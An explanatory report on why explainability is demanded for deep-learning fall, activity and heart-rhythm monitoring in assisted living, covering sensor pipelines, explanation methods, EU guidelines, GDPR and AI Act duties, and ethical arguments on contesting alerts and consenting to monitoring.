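# Explainability of deep-learning monitoring systems in assisted living and eHealth: why it is demanded and what explanation methods deliver

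## What monitoring systems in assisted living do and why their models are opaque

Ambient assisted living (AAL) is technology in a home or care facility that supports older, ill or disabled people. Jovanovic (2022), in *Ambient Assisted Living*, reviewed 108 articles on the artificial intelligence in such systems. The main users were older adults, followed by patients and frail people of various ages. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was among the leading techniques. These networks turn sensor data into alerts without an explanation. Researchers and European ethics guidelines therefore demand explainability, the ability to give people an understandable account of how a system reached a decision.

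eHealth is the wider field of health care that people deliver or support by digital means. It meets AAL in remote monitoring, which Abadir, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the future of artificial intelligence technologies*, divide into active and passive forms. Active monitoring needs the patient to do something on purpose, such as a memory test on a phone. Passive monitoring runs on sensors alone, and a resident need not do anything, or even remember that the sensors exist, for it to go on recording.

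A monitoring service involves many people besides the resident. In a public record of January 2025, the London Borough of Sutton, a council in south London, describes who does what in its own service. The council commissions the service and is legally responsible for the data, while a software company, the Access Group, supplies the algorithms. A second company, Medequip, runs a 24-hour contact centre, where operators see each alert on a dashboard and telephone the resident. If they cannot reach the resident, Medequip sends a responder within 45 minutes. Operators can also call on relatives, care workers, an ambulance or the health service's urgent community team. Residents may refuse the service; if someone lacks the capacity to decide, the council supports a decision in that person's best interests. The operator who acts on an alert therefore works for a different company from the engineers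 who know how alerts are generated.

### Sensors and tasks

Bouchabou, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, group sensors by location: on the person, on objects or in the surroundings. Sensors on objects and in the surroundings, such as door contacts, motion detectors and smart plugs on kettles, record timestamped state changes such as "bathroom motion on", "bathroom motion off" and "front door open". Wearables contain accelerometers, which measure changes in movement, and often a light sensor that tracks the pulse through the skin.

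Cameras give far more detail. *State of the Art of Audio- and Video-Based Solutions for AAL* (2022), by COST Action GoodBrother, a European research network on privacy in monitoring, notes that one camera can record most of what happens in a room and so replace many other sensors, but that people often find cameras and microphones the most intrusive devices. Radar, thermal and infrared sensors are a compromise, since they detect a body and its movement without taking an ordinary picture. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes work that recognises activities from brain signals recorded by electrodes on the scalp.

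Fall detection is the best-known task. Falls kill an estimated 684,000 people a year worldwide, and people who lie on the floor for a long time without help are at greater risk of complications and death. Human activity recognition is the broader task of identifying what a person is doing, such as walking, cooking or sleeping, from sensor data. A third task is detecting changes in routine. The research organisation RAND lists waking at night, moving less, and eating or drinking differently among the early signs of worsening health that home sensors can help identify.

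Monitoring vital signs is the most medical of the tasks. In *Development of an efficient deep learning model for arrhythmia detection*, George, Hulubeac and colleagues (2026) compared older methods with deep networks for sorting smartwatch recordings into three classes of heart rhythm, which is harder when wrist movement disturbs the pulse signal. Heart and movement data can also complement each other. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* describes a patient who was wearing a wristband when their heart stopped. The pulse trace went flat, and about 8 to 10 seconds later the accelerometer registered a large jolt and then stillness. An analyst who did not know about the arrest ran the stored data through a detection algorithm, which placed the loss of pulse at 09:50:17.

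### Services in use

Sutton's service is one of the larger ones with public figures. In 2025, 1,287 households were using it, and the council counted more than 1,800 detected falls in a year, according to BBC News' *AI sensors used in homes of vulnerable people*. Care homes are buying similar equipment. LaingBuisson News' *Cinnamon Care Collection rolls out AI-powered technology across homes* (2026) describes infrared sensors being installed in all 23 homes of a British provider. In the Luyang district of Hefei, in eastern China, over 600 older people who live alone have door sensors and smoke detectors, which together produce around a dozen alerts a day, according to People's Daily's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026).

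Evidence of benefit is weaker than one would expect from these numbers. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025) is an evaluation of three English councils based on interviews with 51 staff and other stakeholders and 19 service users and family carers. Interviewees reported reassurance, safety and better assessments of need, but the evaluators found limited evidence for those effects and could not get the data for an economic analysis.

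Alerts also need interpreting. Margaret Linehan, an 86-year-old Sutton resident with dementia, told BBC News that she had wanted a cup of tea and a biscuit one night, and her son got in touch because the system had detected activity at 02:00.

Suppose a woman of 82 lives alone, with a motion sensor in the bathroom and a sensor on her wrist. At 03:10 the system reports a possible fall to an operator and to her daughter's phone. The wrist sensor has recorded a spike in acceleration, and the bathroom sensor has recorded 50 minutes of motion. The woman may be on the floor trying to get up, she may be unwell, or she may have knocked her hand on the basin during a long but otherwise ordinary visit. One of Sutton's alerts goes off when a resident has not left the bathroom for over an hour, so that rule alone would not have raised an alarm yet. If a learned model raised this alarm, the operator and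 the daughter have good reason to ask what it based the alarm on.

### From signal to alert

Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, specify every step from a worn sensor to an alarm and test the procedure on recordings of 145 real falls by 41 people. Participants wore the sensor on the lower back, where limb movements disturb the signal less than at the wrist.

The accelerometer takes 100 readings a second along three axes, and the system merges each set of three into one magnitude:

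$$M = \sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2 + a_z^2}$$

When the body is at rest, M is 1 g, the pull of gravity. M does not depend on the direction of the acceleration, so the device works at any angle. The system then cuts the stream into overlapping windows of 3 to 60 seconds, starting a new one every second. A 3-second window is a row of 300 numbers. A simple filter then gives each window a score of zero unless M rises above 1.4 g between one and two seconds into the window.

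Windows that pass go to the classifier, which turns each into a score between 0 and 1. Where the classifier is a deep network of the convolutional type, its first layer slides short filters along the window. A filter of length k computes, at each moment t,

$$z_t = \max(0,\; w_1 x_t + w_2 x_{t+1} + \dots + w_k x_{t+k-1} + b)$$

where the x are the readings and the weights w and the constant b come from training. Each filter yields a new series. The second layer filters all of those series together, the third does the same to the output of the second, and the last layer condenses everything into the score.

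Several windows cover each moment, so the system keeps the highest of their scores. It raises an alarm if this score exceeds a threshold τ and merges alarms less than 60 seconds apart.

Lowering τ catches more falls but causes more false alarms. The best of the five classifiers, QUANT, which feeds summary statistics of the signal to a large set of decision trees, detected 75% of falls at τ = 0.5, with 0.35 false alarms an hour. At τ = 0.07 it detected 94%, with 3.41 false alarms an hour. At these rates, one wearer would have about 8 false alarms a day at τ = 0.5 and 82 at τ = 0.07. The rates may well differ in daily life, since each recording lasts only 20 minutes and contains a fall. The deep network in the comparison did worse, detecting 61% of falls at τ = 0.5 with 1.11 false alarms an hour.

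The only opaque step in this path is the classifier, which turns 300 numbers into one. Anyone can state the 1.4 g filter, the threshold and the merging rule, and a care provider can argue about whether avoiding one missed fall justifies two false alarms or ten.

### Why the weights give no reason

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose inner workings people can't use to find the reasons for its output. The term "black box" is slightly misleading, because the engineers who built a network can see all of it, including every weight. But a convolutional layer that takes in 256 series and puts out 256, with filters five steps long, has 256 × 256 × 5 = 327,680 weights, and ten such layers have about 3.3 million.

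Reading the weights would not help explain the model's output. A weight in the sixth layer multiplies a quantity with no unit or name, which the fifth layer mixed from hundreds of others that were themselves mixed in the fourth. The weight's influence also varies from one window to the next, because the max(0, …) in the formula switches a filter off whenever its sum falls below zero. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on labelled examples, and nothing in that process makes any part of the network correspond to a knee, a floor or a bathroom.

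Older methods started from features that people could name. Bouchabou and colleagues describe a basic scheme for a home with 34 sensors. It counts how often each sensor fired in a time window and adds the time of the first event, the time of the last, and the duration, giving 37 numbers that a person can read. Engineers had to design such features by hand, with no systematic way of finding good ones. Deep networks took over because they learn their own features from the raw signal, but those features don't come with readable names.

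Models in this field can be opaque without being deep networks. QUANT's many trees, for example, are hard to follow. Sutton's service uses fixed rules and simple statistics for many of its alerts, but its model for unusual behaviour combines several instances of two machine-learning methods, neither of them a deep network. The supplier added a separate technique to identify which sensor had caused an anomaly. In the supplier's test, which used data generated by its own employees, the model scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

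Good test results can't easily replace explanations of a fall detector's decisions, because real falls are hard to record. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that recording 100 real falls takes about 100,000 days of monitoring. Many developers therefore train and test on falls that young, healthy volunteers act out in a laboratory, where accuracies above 95% are common. In the paper's comparison, the models with the most parameters did very well on acted falls and much worse on real ones. A care provider who has only the laboratory figure cannot tell whether the model responds to falling or to the way volunteers drop onto a mat.

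The data make these models even harder to explain. When an explanation method highlights part of a photograph, most people can see whether it shows a person on the floor or a coat on a chair, but when it highlights half a second of an acceleration trace, they see only a bump in a line. Kundu and colleagues describe activity data as noisy, strongly correlated and only indirectly related to the activities the model has to name, so an explanation must first translate the signal into something a person recognises. Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and Buades-Rubio (2024), in *Deep Learning for Computer Vision based Activity Recognition and Fall Detection*, list visual checking of the data as one advantage of cameras. But to protect residents' privacy, Sutton and the British care-home provider both chose systems without cameras, and a pilot for up to 50 homes in Kuala Lumpur will use radar and thermal sensors,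 as AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026) reports. Whoever reviews an alert from these systems therefore lacks the easiest way of checking it.

### Kinds of explanation

There are two broad ways to explain a model's output. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. *GeXSe (Generative Explanatory Sensor System)* (2023) gives the example of a decision tree that classifies activities from sensor data. A user can follow the branches to see which conditions led to the result. The other way is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method, applied after training, explains an opaque model's output. Many such methods score each sensor or moment for its contribution to the output.

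Kundu and colleagues find that post-hoc methods dominate research on activity recognition because developers can attach them to an accurate network without rebuilding it. They judge that interpretable models give more faithful explanations but need carefully designed inputs and transfer less easily between datasets. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model because a separate procedure produces it, whereas the path through a decision tree is the model's computation itself.

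Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model, such as which sensors count most across all alerts. It helps a supplier choose sensors or a council check for bias before buying. A local explanation covers one output. The operator who reads the 03:10 alert needs a local explanation, because wrist acceleration may be the strongest signal across thousands of alerts even though the 50 minutes in the bathroom triggered the alert that night.

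## What European guidelines and law ask for under the name of transparency

The operator who reads the 03:10 alert and the 82-year-old woman in the bathroom would both like to know what set it off. In the European Union, whether anyone owes them an answer depends on non-binding ethics guidelines and three bodies of law: data protection law, the AI Act and the rules on medical devices. Sutton's service is outside the EU and under British law, so we will assume that the woman lives in an EU country.

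### The 2019 ethics guidelines

The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The group's 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society. They received more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019).

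According to a notice at the front of the guidelines, the expert group is solely responsible for their contents. Commission staff helped prepare the text, but it is not an official Commission position. Citing it as proof that "the EU requires explainable AI" overstates its authority.

The experts started from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that processes are transparent, that people openly communicate a system's purpose and capabilities, and that decisions are explainable as far as possible. The experts derived seven requirements for developers and users of AI from these principles. One of them, transparency, puts explicability into practice and has three parts. Traceability means documenting a system's data, processes and decisions so that someone can trace an error to its source. Explainability covers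 both how the system reached a decision and why an organisation uses it. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its capabilities and limits are.

A monitoring service can have any one of these parts without the other two. For example, a supplier might store the wrist readings from 03:10, the bathroom events, the model version, the score, the threshold and notes on who labelled the training data. The service is then traceable, because after a false alert an engineer can rerun the night and find out whether a sensor was faulty. But the operator may still see only the words "possible fall", and the resident may never have heard that a learned model is involved.

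A dashboard might give the operator an explanation such as "main cause: 50 minutes of movement in the bathroom". But if the system discards its readings after an hour, nobody can check that explanation in the morning. The daughter may also still believe that a nurse looks at the sensor data before her phone rings.

A supplier can also provide communication without the other elements of transparency. It might give the woman an accurate leaflet at installation stating how many falls the detector misses and how many false alarms to expect. She would then know how far to trust alerts in general, but she would learn nothing about this particular alert, and neither would an engineer if nobody had kept the data.

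### How far the guidelines go on explanation

The experts asked only that decisions be explainable "to the extent possible" to everyone affected, directly or indirectly, which includes the daughter as well as the woman. They did not say what may limit that extent. If a supplier picks a deep network where a decision tree would have caught as many falls, its decisions cannot be explained only because of that choice. The experts had seen this problem, because in a list of questions attached to the 2019 text they encouraged developers to try the simplest and most interpretable model for the job, but they did not make this a condition of the principle itself. They also warned that more explainability may mean less accuracy, which a supplier can cite to defend choosing the deep network.

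Where nobody can establish why a model produced an output, the guidelines propose traceability, auditability (letting outsiders examine the system) and open communication about its capabilities instead, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. On this reading, a supplier could satisfy the principle without explaining a single alert, as long as it keeps good records, admits auditors and publishes its error rates. That may be acceptable to a council choosing between suppliers, but it is little help to the operator who has to judge an alert at 03:10, long before any audit.

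Under the guidelines, how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how severe the consequences are if an output is wrong. They contrast poor shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with decisions on parole. A fall detector can make both minor and serious errors. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call and some lost sleep, while a missed fall can be fatal. By this test, the need for explanation is greater on nights when the system raises no alarm, although there is then no alert for anyone to ask about.

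The experts wanted people to be able to demand an explanation when a system significantly affects their lives. The explanation should be timely and suited to the recipient, such as a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. One alert may therefore need several explanations. An operator with a minute to spare can use a single line about the bathroom, while an inspector investigating a death will want the stored readings and the error rates. A timely and suitable explanation for a resident with dementia is less obvious, and the guidelines don't describe one.

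The experts asked for particular attention to vulnerable groups, including children and people with disabilities, and to situations in which one side has much more power or information than the other, such as that of a monitoring company and a frail resident. But this is general guidance on applying all four principles, and the experts did not write that vulnerable people are entitled to a fuller explanation than anyone else. That conclusion needs a separate moral argument.

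After a pilot that closed in December 2019, the group turned its attached questions into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a self-assessment checklist published in July 2020. Its section on transparency follows the same three parts. The traceability questions cover whether developers can trace which data and which model led to a given decision. There are only two questions on explainability: whether the developers explained the system's decisions to its users, and whether they keep surveying users to find out if they understand. The second is demanding, since few suppliers of home sensors could point to such a survey. However, the list is voluntary and nobody checks the answers.

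### The right to an explanation in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does give the woman enforceable rights. Under Articles 13 and 14, the organisation that controls her data must tell her about automated decision-making when it obtains the data. Under Article 15, she can ask again at any time. In each case, the organisation must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her what consequences to expect.

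These entitlements apply to the decisions described in Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, they keep the right to have a human step in, to give their view and to contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, not in Article 22. Recital 71 is part of the preamble and has no binding force of its own, and for years it was uncertain whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

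The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. The credit company told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weighting. The score it disclosed to her made her look like a very good risk, which didn't fit with the refusal. An expert for the Vienna court thought the company should hand over the formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after her own.

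The judges instead held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The company must give an explanation even if the mechanism is complex. The judges added that, in a profiling case like this one, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

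If the ruling were applied to monitoring, a supplier could not answer the woman by sending her the weights of its network or by saying that the network is too complex to explain. The supplier could instead tell her that the system would not have raised the alarm if the bathroom sensor had gone quiet ten minutes earlier. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the input that would have changed the output, and the judges come close to recommending it.

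The words "actually applied" matter as much, because CK had received an account of her score that was easy to understand but did not match what had happened to her. The judges required the company to explain how it had reached her actual result. A supplier that answers with a post-hoc explanation is therefore at legal risk if that explanation does not describe the model accurately. Research papers call this accuracy faithfulness, meaning the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on.

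Suppliers will often reply that their model is a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A member state may not decide the outcome in advance, as Austria had done with a rule that generally refused access when a trade secret was at stake.

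It is doubtful that a fall alert triggers any of these rights, because a human operator reads it and telephones before anything else happens. But human involvement alone does not rule them out. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. An operator who sends a responder to every unanswered alert arguably relies on the model just as heavily, although no contract is at stake.

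The effect on the person must also be significant. A phone call at night probably isn't, but a stranger letting himself into her bathroom might be. A decision that she can no longer live alone, based on six months of alerts, surely would be. The clearest case may again be the missed fall, because no one reviews the windows that the model scores as harmless. No court has yet had to decide whether not raising an alert counts as a decision.

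If the alert falls outside Article 22, the woman still has the right to a copy of her personal data. That should include her sensor records and probably the scores the system computed about her, since the Court treats data that a company generates about a person as that person's data. She would then have some of the benefits of what the 2019 guidelines call traceability, but no explanation. Article 15 could also be read as giving her a right to information about the system's logic, because it grants that information "at least" for Article 22 decisions.

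Records of falls and heart rhythms are probably health data. Article 22(4) permits solely automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and requires safeguards in either case. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to give explicit consent, so fully automating the response would require a law that permits it on public-interest grounds.

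### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, says it is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision, and so to judge whether it treated someone unfairly. Apart from bans, the strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it falls under the product safety laws listed in Annex I, or because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public services.

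The Act also distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it in their work. In a service like Sutton's, the software company would be the provider. The council is the most obvious deployer, and the contact centre may be one too. Five of the Act's articles concern transparency.

| Article | Who owes what to whom | Which systems |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | All high-risk systems |
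| 14 | Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | All high-risk systems |
| 26 | Deployers must assign trained people to oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months | All high-risk systems |
| 26(11) | Deployers must tell people that a system makes or assists decisions about them | Annex III only |
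| 50 | Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system | Any system that interacts directly with people |
| 86 | Deployers must explain to an affected person the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Annex III only, except critical infrastructure |

Articles 13 and 14 serve the operator far more than the resident. Under Article 13, the instructions must include, "where applicable", information that helps deployers explain or interpret an output. No article prescribes a method. A provider could attach a separate explanation tool to a deep network, build an interpretable model, or argue that clear instructions and a confidence score are enough. Article 14 does mention interpretation tools as a means of oversight, and it requires that overseers stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.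 Standards bodies and courts still have to work out how much explanation makes a system "sufficiently transparent".

Article 86 is the only one of these articles that gives the affected person a right to an explanation of a decision. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions in which a human took part, but it applies only to systems listed in Annex III. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, leave Article 86 and Annex III unchanged.

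Under the AI Act, patients therefore still have no right to an explanation when a device is high-risk only because it is a medical product, and Article 26(11) does not oblige the clinic to tell them about the AI system either. They have to rely on the GDPR, under which the right to an explanation is firm only if the decision was solely automated. The decision is not solely automated if a cardiologist reads every alert before acting, as good practice would suggest. This review protects patients from the machine's mistakes, but it also removes their clearest claim to an explanation. Doctors also have duties to inform patients under national law, but those duties were not written with neural networks in mind.

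Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. An automated voice that calls a resident to ask whether she has fallen must be recognisable as a machine. A sensor on the bathroom ceiling does not interact with her in this sense, so the article does not oblige anyone to tell her that a model analyses its signal. However, deployers, including care homes, that use AI to infer emotions from a person's face, voice or other biometric data must tell the people exposed to it. Emotion recognition is also on the Annex III list.

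Providers and deployers also have a weaker duty, which applies whatever the system's risk category, to take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate their systems. These measures must take into account the people on whom the systems will be used. Since July 2026 the law has stated that providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A monitoring service's contact centre could probably comply by giving its staff a short course on what the fall detector can and cannot detect.

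### Dates and exemptions

Most of the duties in the table do not apply yet. The legislators moved the deadlines in July 2026 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Commentators give different dates for this change. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, made its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

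The duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk products under Annex I on 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, as the law firm COBALT points out. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the legislators postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the legislators also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a resident who invoked it today would probably not succeed.

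If a high-risk system is already on the market when the AI Act's transparency duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, which would matter for a municipal telecare service. A private clinic, however, could lawfully keep using an unchanged heart monitor that was put on the market in early 2028 without the duties ever applying to the device.

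The amendment also lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 (including Article 13) and 17 to 25 of the Act for products under Annex I where existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify where this is the case by 2 August 2027. Medical devices are an obvious candidate because the European Union names the medical device regulation among the product laws concerned. It will be debatable whether instructions written for an ordinary device protect a patient as well as a duty to make outputs interpretable. The deployer's duties in Article 26 do not change.

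### A watch, a heart monitor and a queue of emergency calls

The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. In the general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), it acknowledges that they are not binding. Only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively, but authorities will probably start from the guidelines anyway. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised the final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

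The first example is an ordinary consumer watch with a function that detects hard falls and calls a relative. Under the product route described in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. The watch contains a radio, so it is covered by EU radio equipment law, which is included in Annex I.

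There are good grounds for calling the fall detector a safety component. Since July the Act has defined a safety function as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety, and limiting the harm from a fall appears to fit that definition. The draft's examples include detecting situations that may lead to physical harm, and the Commission counts false negatives among the failures that can endanger people. However, the Act refers to a function that a component fulfils "for that product", and its preamble concerns risks that a product generates. A watch that detects falls does not create the risk of falling. A manufacturer could argue that a safety component is something like the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger, and that a device which reports an accident originating outside the product is different in kind.

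The argument hardly matters, because the watch does not meet the other condition. Manufacturers may assess the safety of their own radio equipment, without an outside body or an obligatory standard. Some radio products do need an outside check for other reasons, such as interference with other signals, but under an amendment of July 2026, a check required solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety does not count. The consumer watch is therefore very likely not high-risk. The same reasoning should apply to most motion sensors, door contacts and radar units in homes, unless the manufacturer gives them a medical purpose, and would leave much of ambient assisted living outside the Act's strictest rules.

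If the daughter bought the watch, there is no deployer either, because the Act excludes private, non-professional users from that term, so nobody has to train an overseer or keep logs. The woman can exercise her GDPR rights against the company that processes the data, and consumer law covers false advertising.

The nearest comparison that the European Commission discusses is a thermostat that learns a household's routine to save energy. It is ordinarily not a safety component, because a failure means discomfort or a higher bill. The Commission adds in a footnote that this can change with the design and the foreseeable conditions of use, in particular where children and vulnerable users are concerned. A heating fault in January, for example, could be dangerous for an 82-year-old woman. The user's age and health can therefore affect whether something is a safety component, but they cannot make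 up for a missing third-party assessment.

A certified heart monitor is much easier to classify. If its software sorts pulse recordings into classes of heart rhythm and the manufacturer sells it for monitoring patients, the software has a medical purpose and comes under the medical device regulation of 2017. That regulation puts software that monitors physiological processes in class IIa or higher, and in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger. Every device in those classes needs a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The monitor therefore meets both conditions and will be high-risk from 2 August 2028.

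Until then, the medical device rules are the main source of product duties. Manufacturers must provide instructions that cover the device's intended purpose, performance and remaining risks. If patients use the device themselves, the instructions must be easy for a layperson to understand and apply. These duties correspond to what the 2019 guidelines call communication. Manufacturers must also keep technical documentation and follow up on problems after sale, which gives regulators a good deal of traceability. The rules give patients no right to learn why a monitor classed a particular recording as an irregular rhythm. The AI Act will add duties towards the clinic in 2028, but because of the limit in Article 86, it will not give patients this right either.

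Whether a function counts as high-risk depends heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose. A watch can combine a heart-rhythm function certified as a medical device with a fall detector that its maker presents as a convenience. The wearer could reasonably regard both as health features, but from 2028 only the heart-rhythm function will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

Software that ranks emergency calls is high-risk under point 5(d) of Annex III, which covers AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls from people, dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities among them, or triage patients in emergency care. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has a separate part on this point. From 2 December 2027, an ambulance service that uses such software will have to tell callers about it.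 A patient who came to harm after the software placed them low in the queue will be able to demand an explanation under Article 86, even if a human dispatcher made the final decision.

Systems on the list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task such as turning speech into text. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people do not qualify, and a ranking that draws on a caller's medical history would be profiling.

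Home monitoring may fall into this category at the contact centre, where software ranks incoming alerts by urgency. The first limb of point 5(d) does not fit, because an alert from a wrist sensor is hardly an emergency call from a person. The limb about priorities in dispatch might apply if the software decides which resident the responders visit first. But a private team that promises to arrive within 45 minutes may or may not count as an emergency first response service, and the provider will have to decide whether it does before selling the ranking software. If the team does count, a resident whose alert was ranked low can require the contact centre to explain the software's role.

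## Why opaque models are harder to accept in the care of older and vulnerable people

The 2019 guidelines do not explain why an unexplained output should be worse for a frail resident than for anyone else. Four arguments could supply a reason, based on contesting decisions, consenting to monitoring, acting on alerts and finding faults in a model. Some are much stronger than others, and each requires a different kind of explanation.

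### Contesting a decision

The argument from contestability runs as follows:

1. People should be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them.
2. To contest a decision, a person has to know which facts and inferences it rests on.
3. An opaque model supplies neither.
4. So people cannot contest decisions that rest on an opaque model.

Whether people need a model's reasons to challenge its output depends on the kind of decision. If an operator telephones an 82-year-old woman about a possible fall, she can refute the alert by answering and saying that she is in bed. She does not need the model's reasons, because she knows better than any sensor whether she is on the floor. But suppose that after six months the system reports a steady decline, and her daughter and a social worker start discussing a care home. Saying that she feels fine will do little to change their minds. If she knew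 that the report was based mainly on more frequent visits to the bathroom at night, she could point out that her doctor put her on water tablets in March.

Dementia would weaken her position further, because the people around her may trust the sensor record over her memory. Ho (2020), in *Are we ready for artificial intelligence health monitoring in elder care?*, notes that people tend to see algorithms as more objective than humans. Ho raises the possibility that carers might therefore use a system's output to back up their own advice, and that an older person who rejects a safety recommendation might face extra scrutiny. The woman may also hesitate to argue with a daughter who does her shopping, or with a care provider she would struggle to replace.

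Zerilli and colleagues, as reported in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), object that we demand more of machines than of people, who are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. For example, a daughter may say that her mother no longer eats properly when her real motive is her own exhaustion. We can't read her mind either, yet we let her take part in the decision about her mother's care.

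The objection is right about motives, but the reasons people give can still be checked. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement is good. The daughter's claim about eating is a justification, and the social worker can check it by looking in the fridge, whatever the daughter's motives are. A risk score alone gives the social worker nothing comparable to check, so asking for checkable grounds holds the machine to the same standard as the daughter.

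If a daughter says her mother cannot live alone because the fridge is empty, and it turns out to be well stocked, the daughter has to find another reason or change her mind, and the others in the room can see her do it. A model's score will change only if the resident corrects a fact that the model used, so a plausible explanation is not enough. Decisions about where and how someone lives therefore call for a local explanation that is faithful to the model and names facts the resident or her advocate can check. A counterfactual would suit her well, for example that the system would have reported no decline if she had made two fewer bathroom visits a night.

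### Consenting to constant monitoring

Home monitoring runs day and night, and it is normally acceptable only if the resident consents. Her consent is valid only if she understands what she is agreeing to. On a demanding view, that includes understanding how the system turns her movements into alerts. Nobody can explain this if the model is opaque, so on that view nobody could validly consent to being monitored by one.

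The argument is weak in requiring the resident to understand the mechanism, since patients consent to drugs whose workings even their doctors do not know. She needs to know what the sensors record, who sees the records, what the system infers from them, what happens after an alert and how often the system is wrong. An installer can tell her nearly all of this about a deep network, and using a simple rule instead does not ensure that she is told any of it.

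Opaque models make it harder to tell older people what a monitoring system may infer about them. Ho describes sensors that track walking speed, time out of the home and daily activity, and that may pick up signs of cognitive decline. A woman who accepts a fall detector has not thereby agreed to be tested for dementia. If her supplier adds a learned score for "unusual behaviour" and cannot explain what affects the score, it cannot promise her that the score does not reflect her memory.

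Vulnerability raises problems of consent that have little to do with the type of model. Ho observes that people may gradually lose the capacity to give or withdraw consent as their illness progresses, while the risk of unobserved deterioration grows. Relatives often want monitoring more than the person being monitored does. In a study Ho cites, the adult children of people who receive meals at home from the charity Meals on Wheels liked home monitoring more than their parents did.

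In *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, Rowlands (2026) summarises an essay by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. The device records coughs, toilet flushes and snippets of private conversation. Blum sought his father's consent but questions whether a man of 86 can really understand what he is agreeing to. Age alone is a poor reason for that doubt, since many people half his age could not say what such a device infers either. A friend of Blum's made a better point when she told him she would like "the right to fall down" in old age.

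Opting out can be difficult even for people who understand the system well. According to Ho, many systems are hard to adapt to a user's wishes, and users who want some control back may abandon the device or try to trick it. A study that Ho cites followed users of a remote health monitor and found that the longer they used it, the more they felt that those close to them wanted them to use it.

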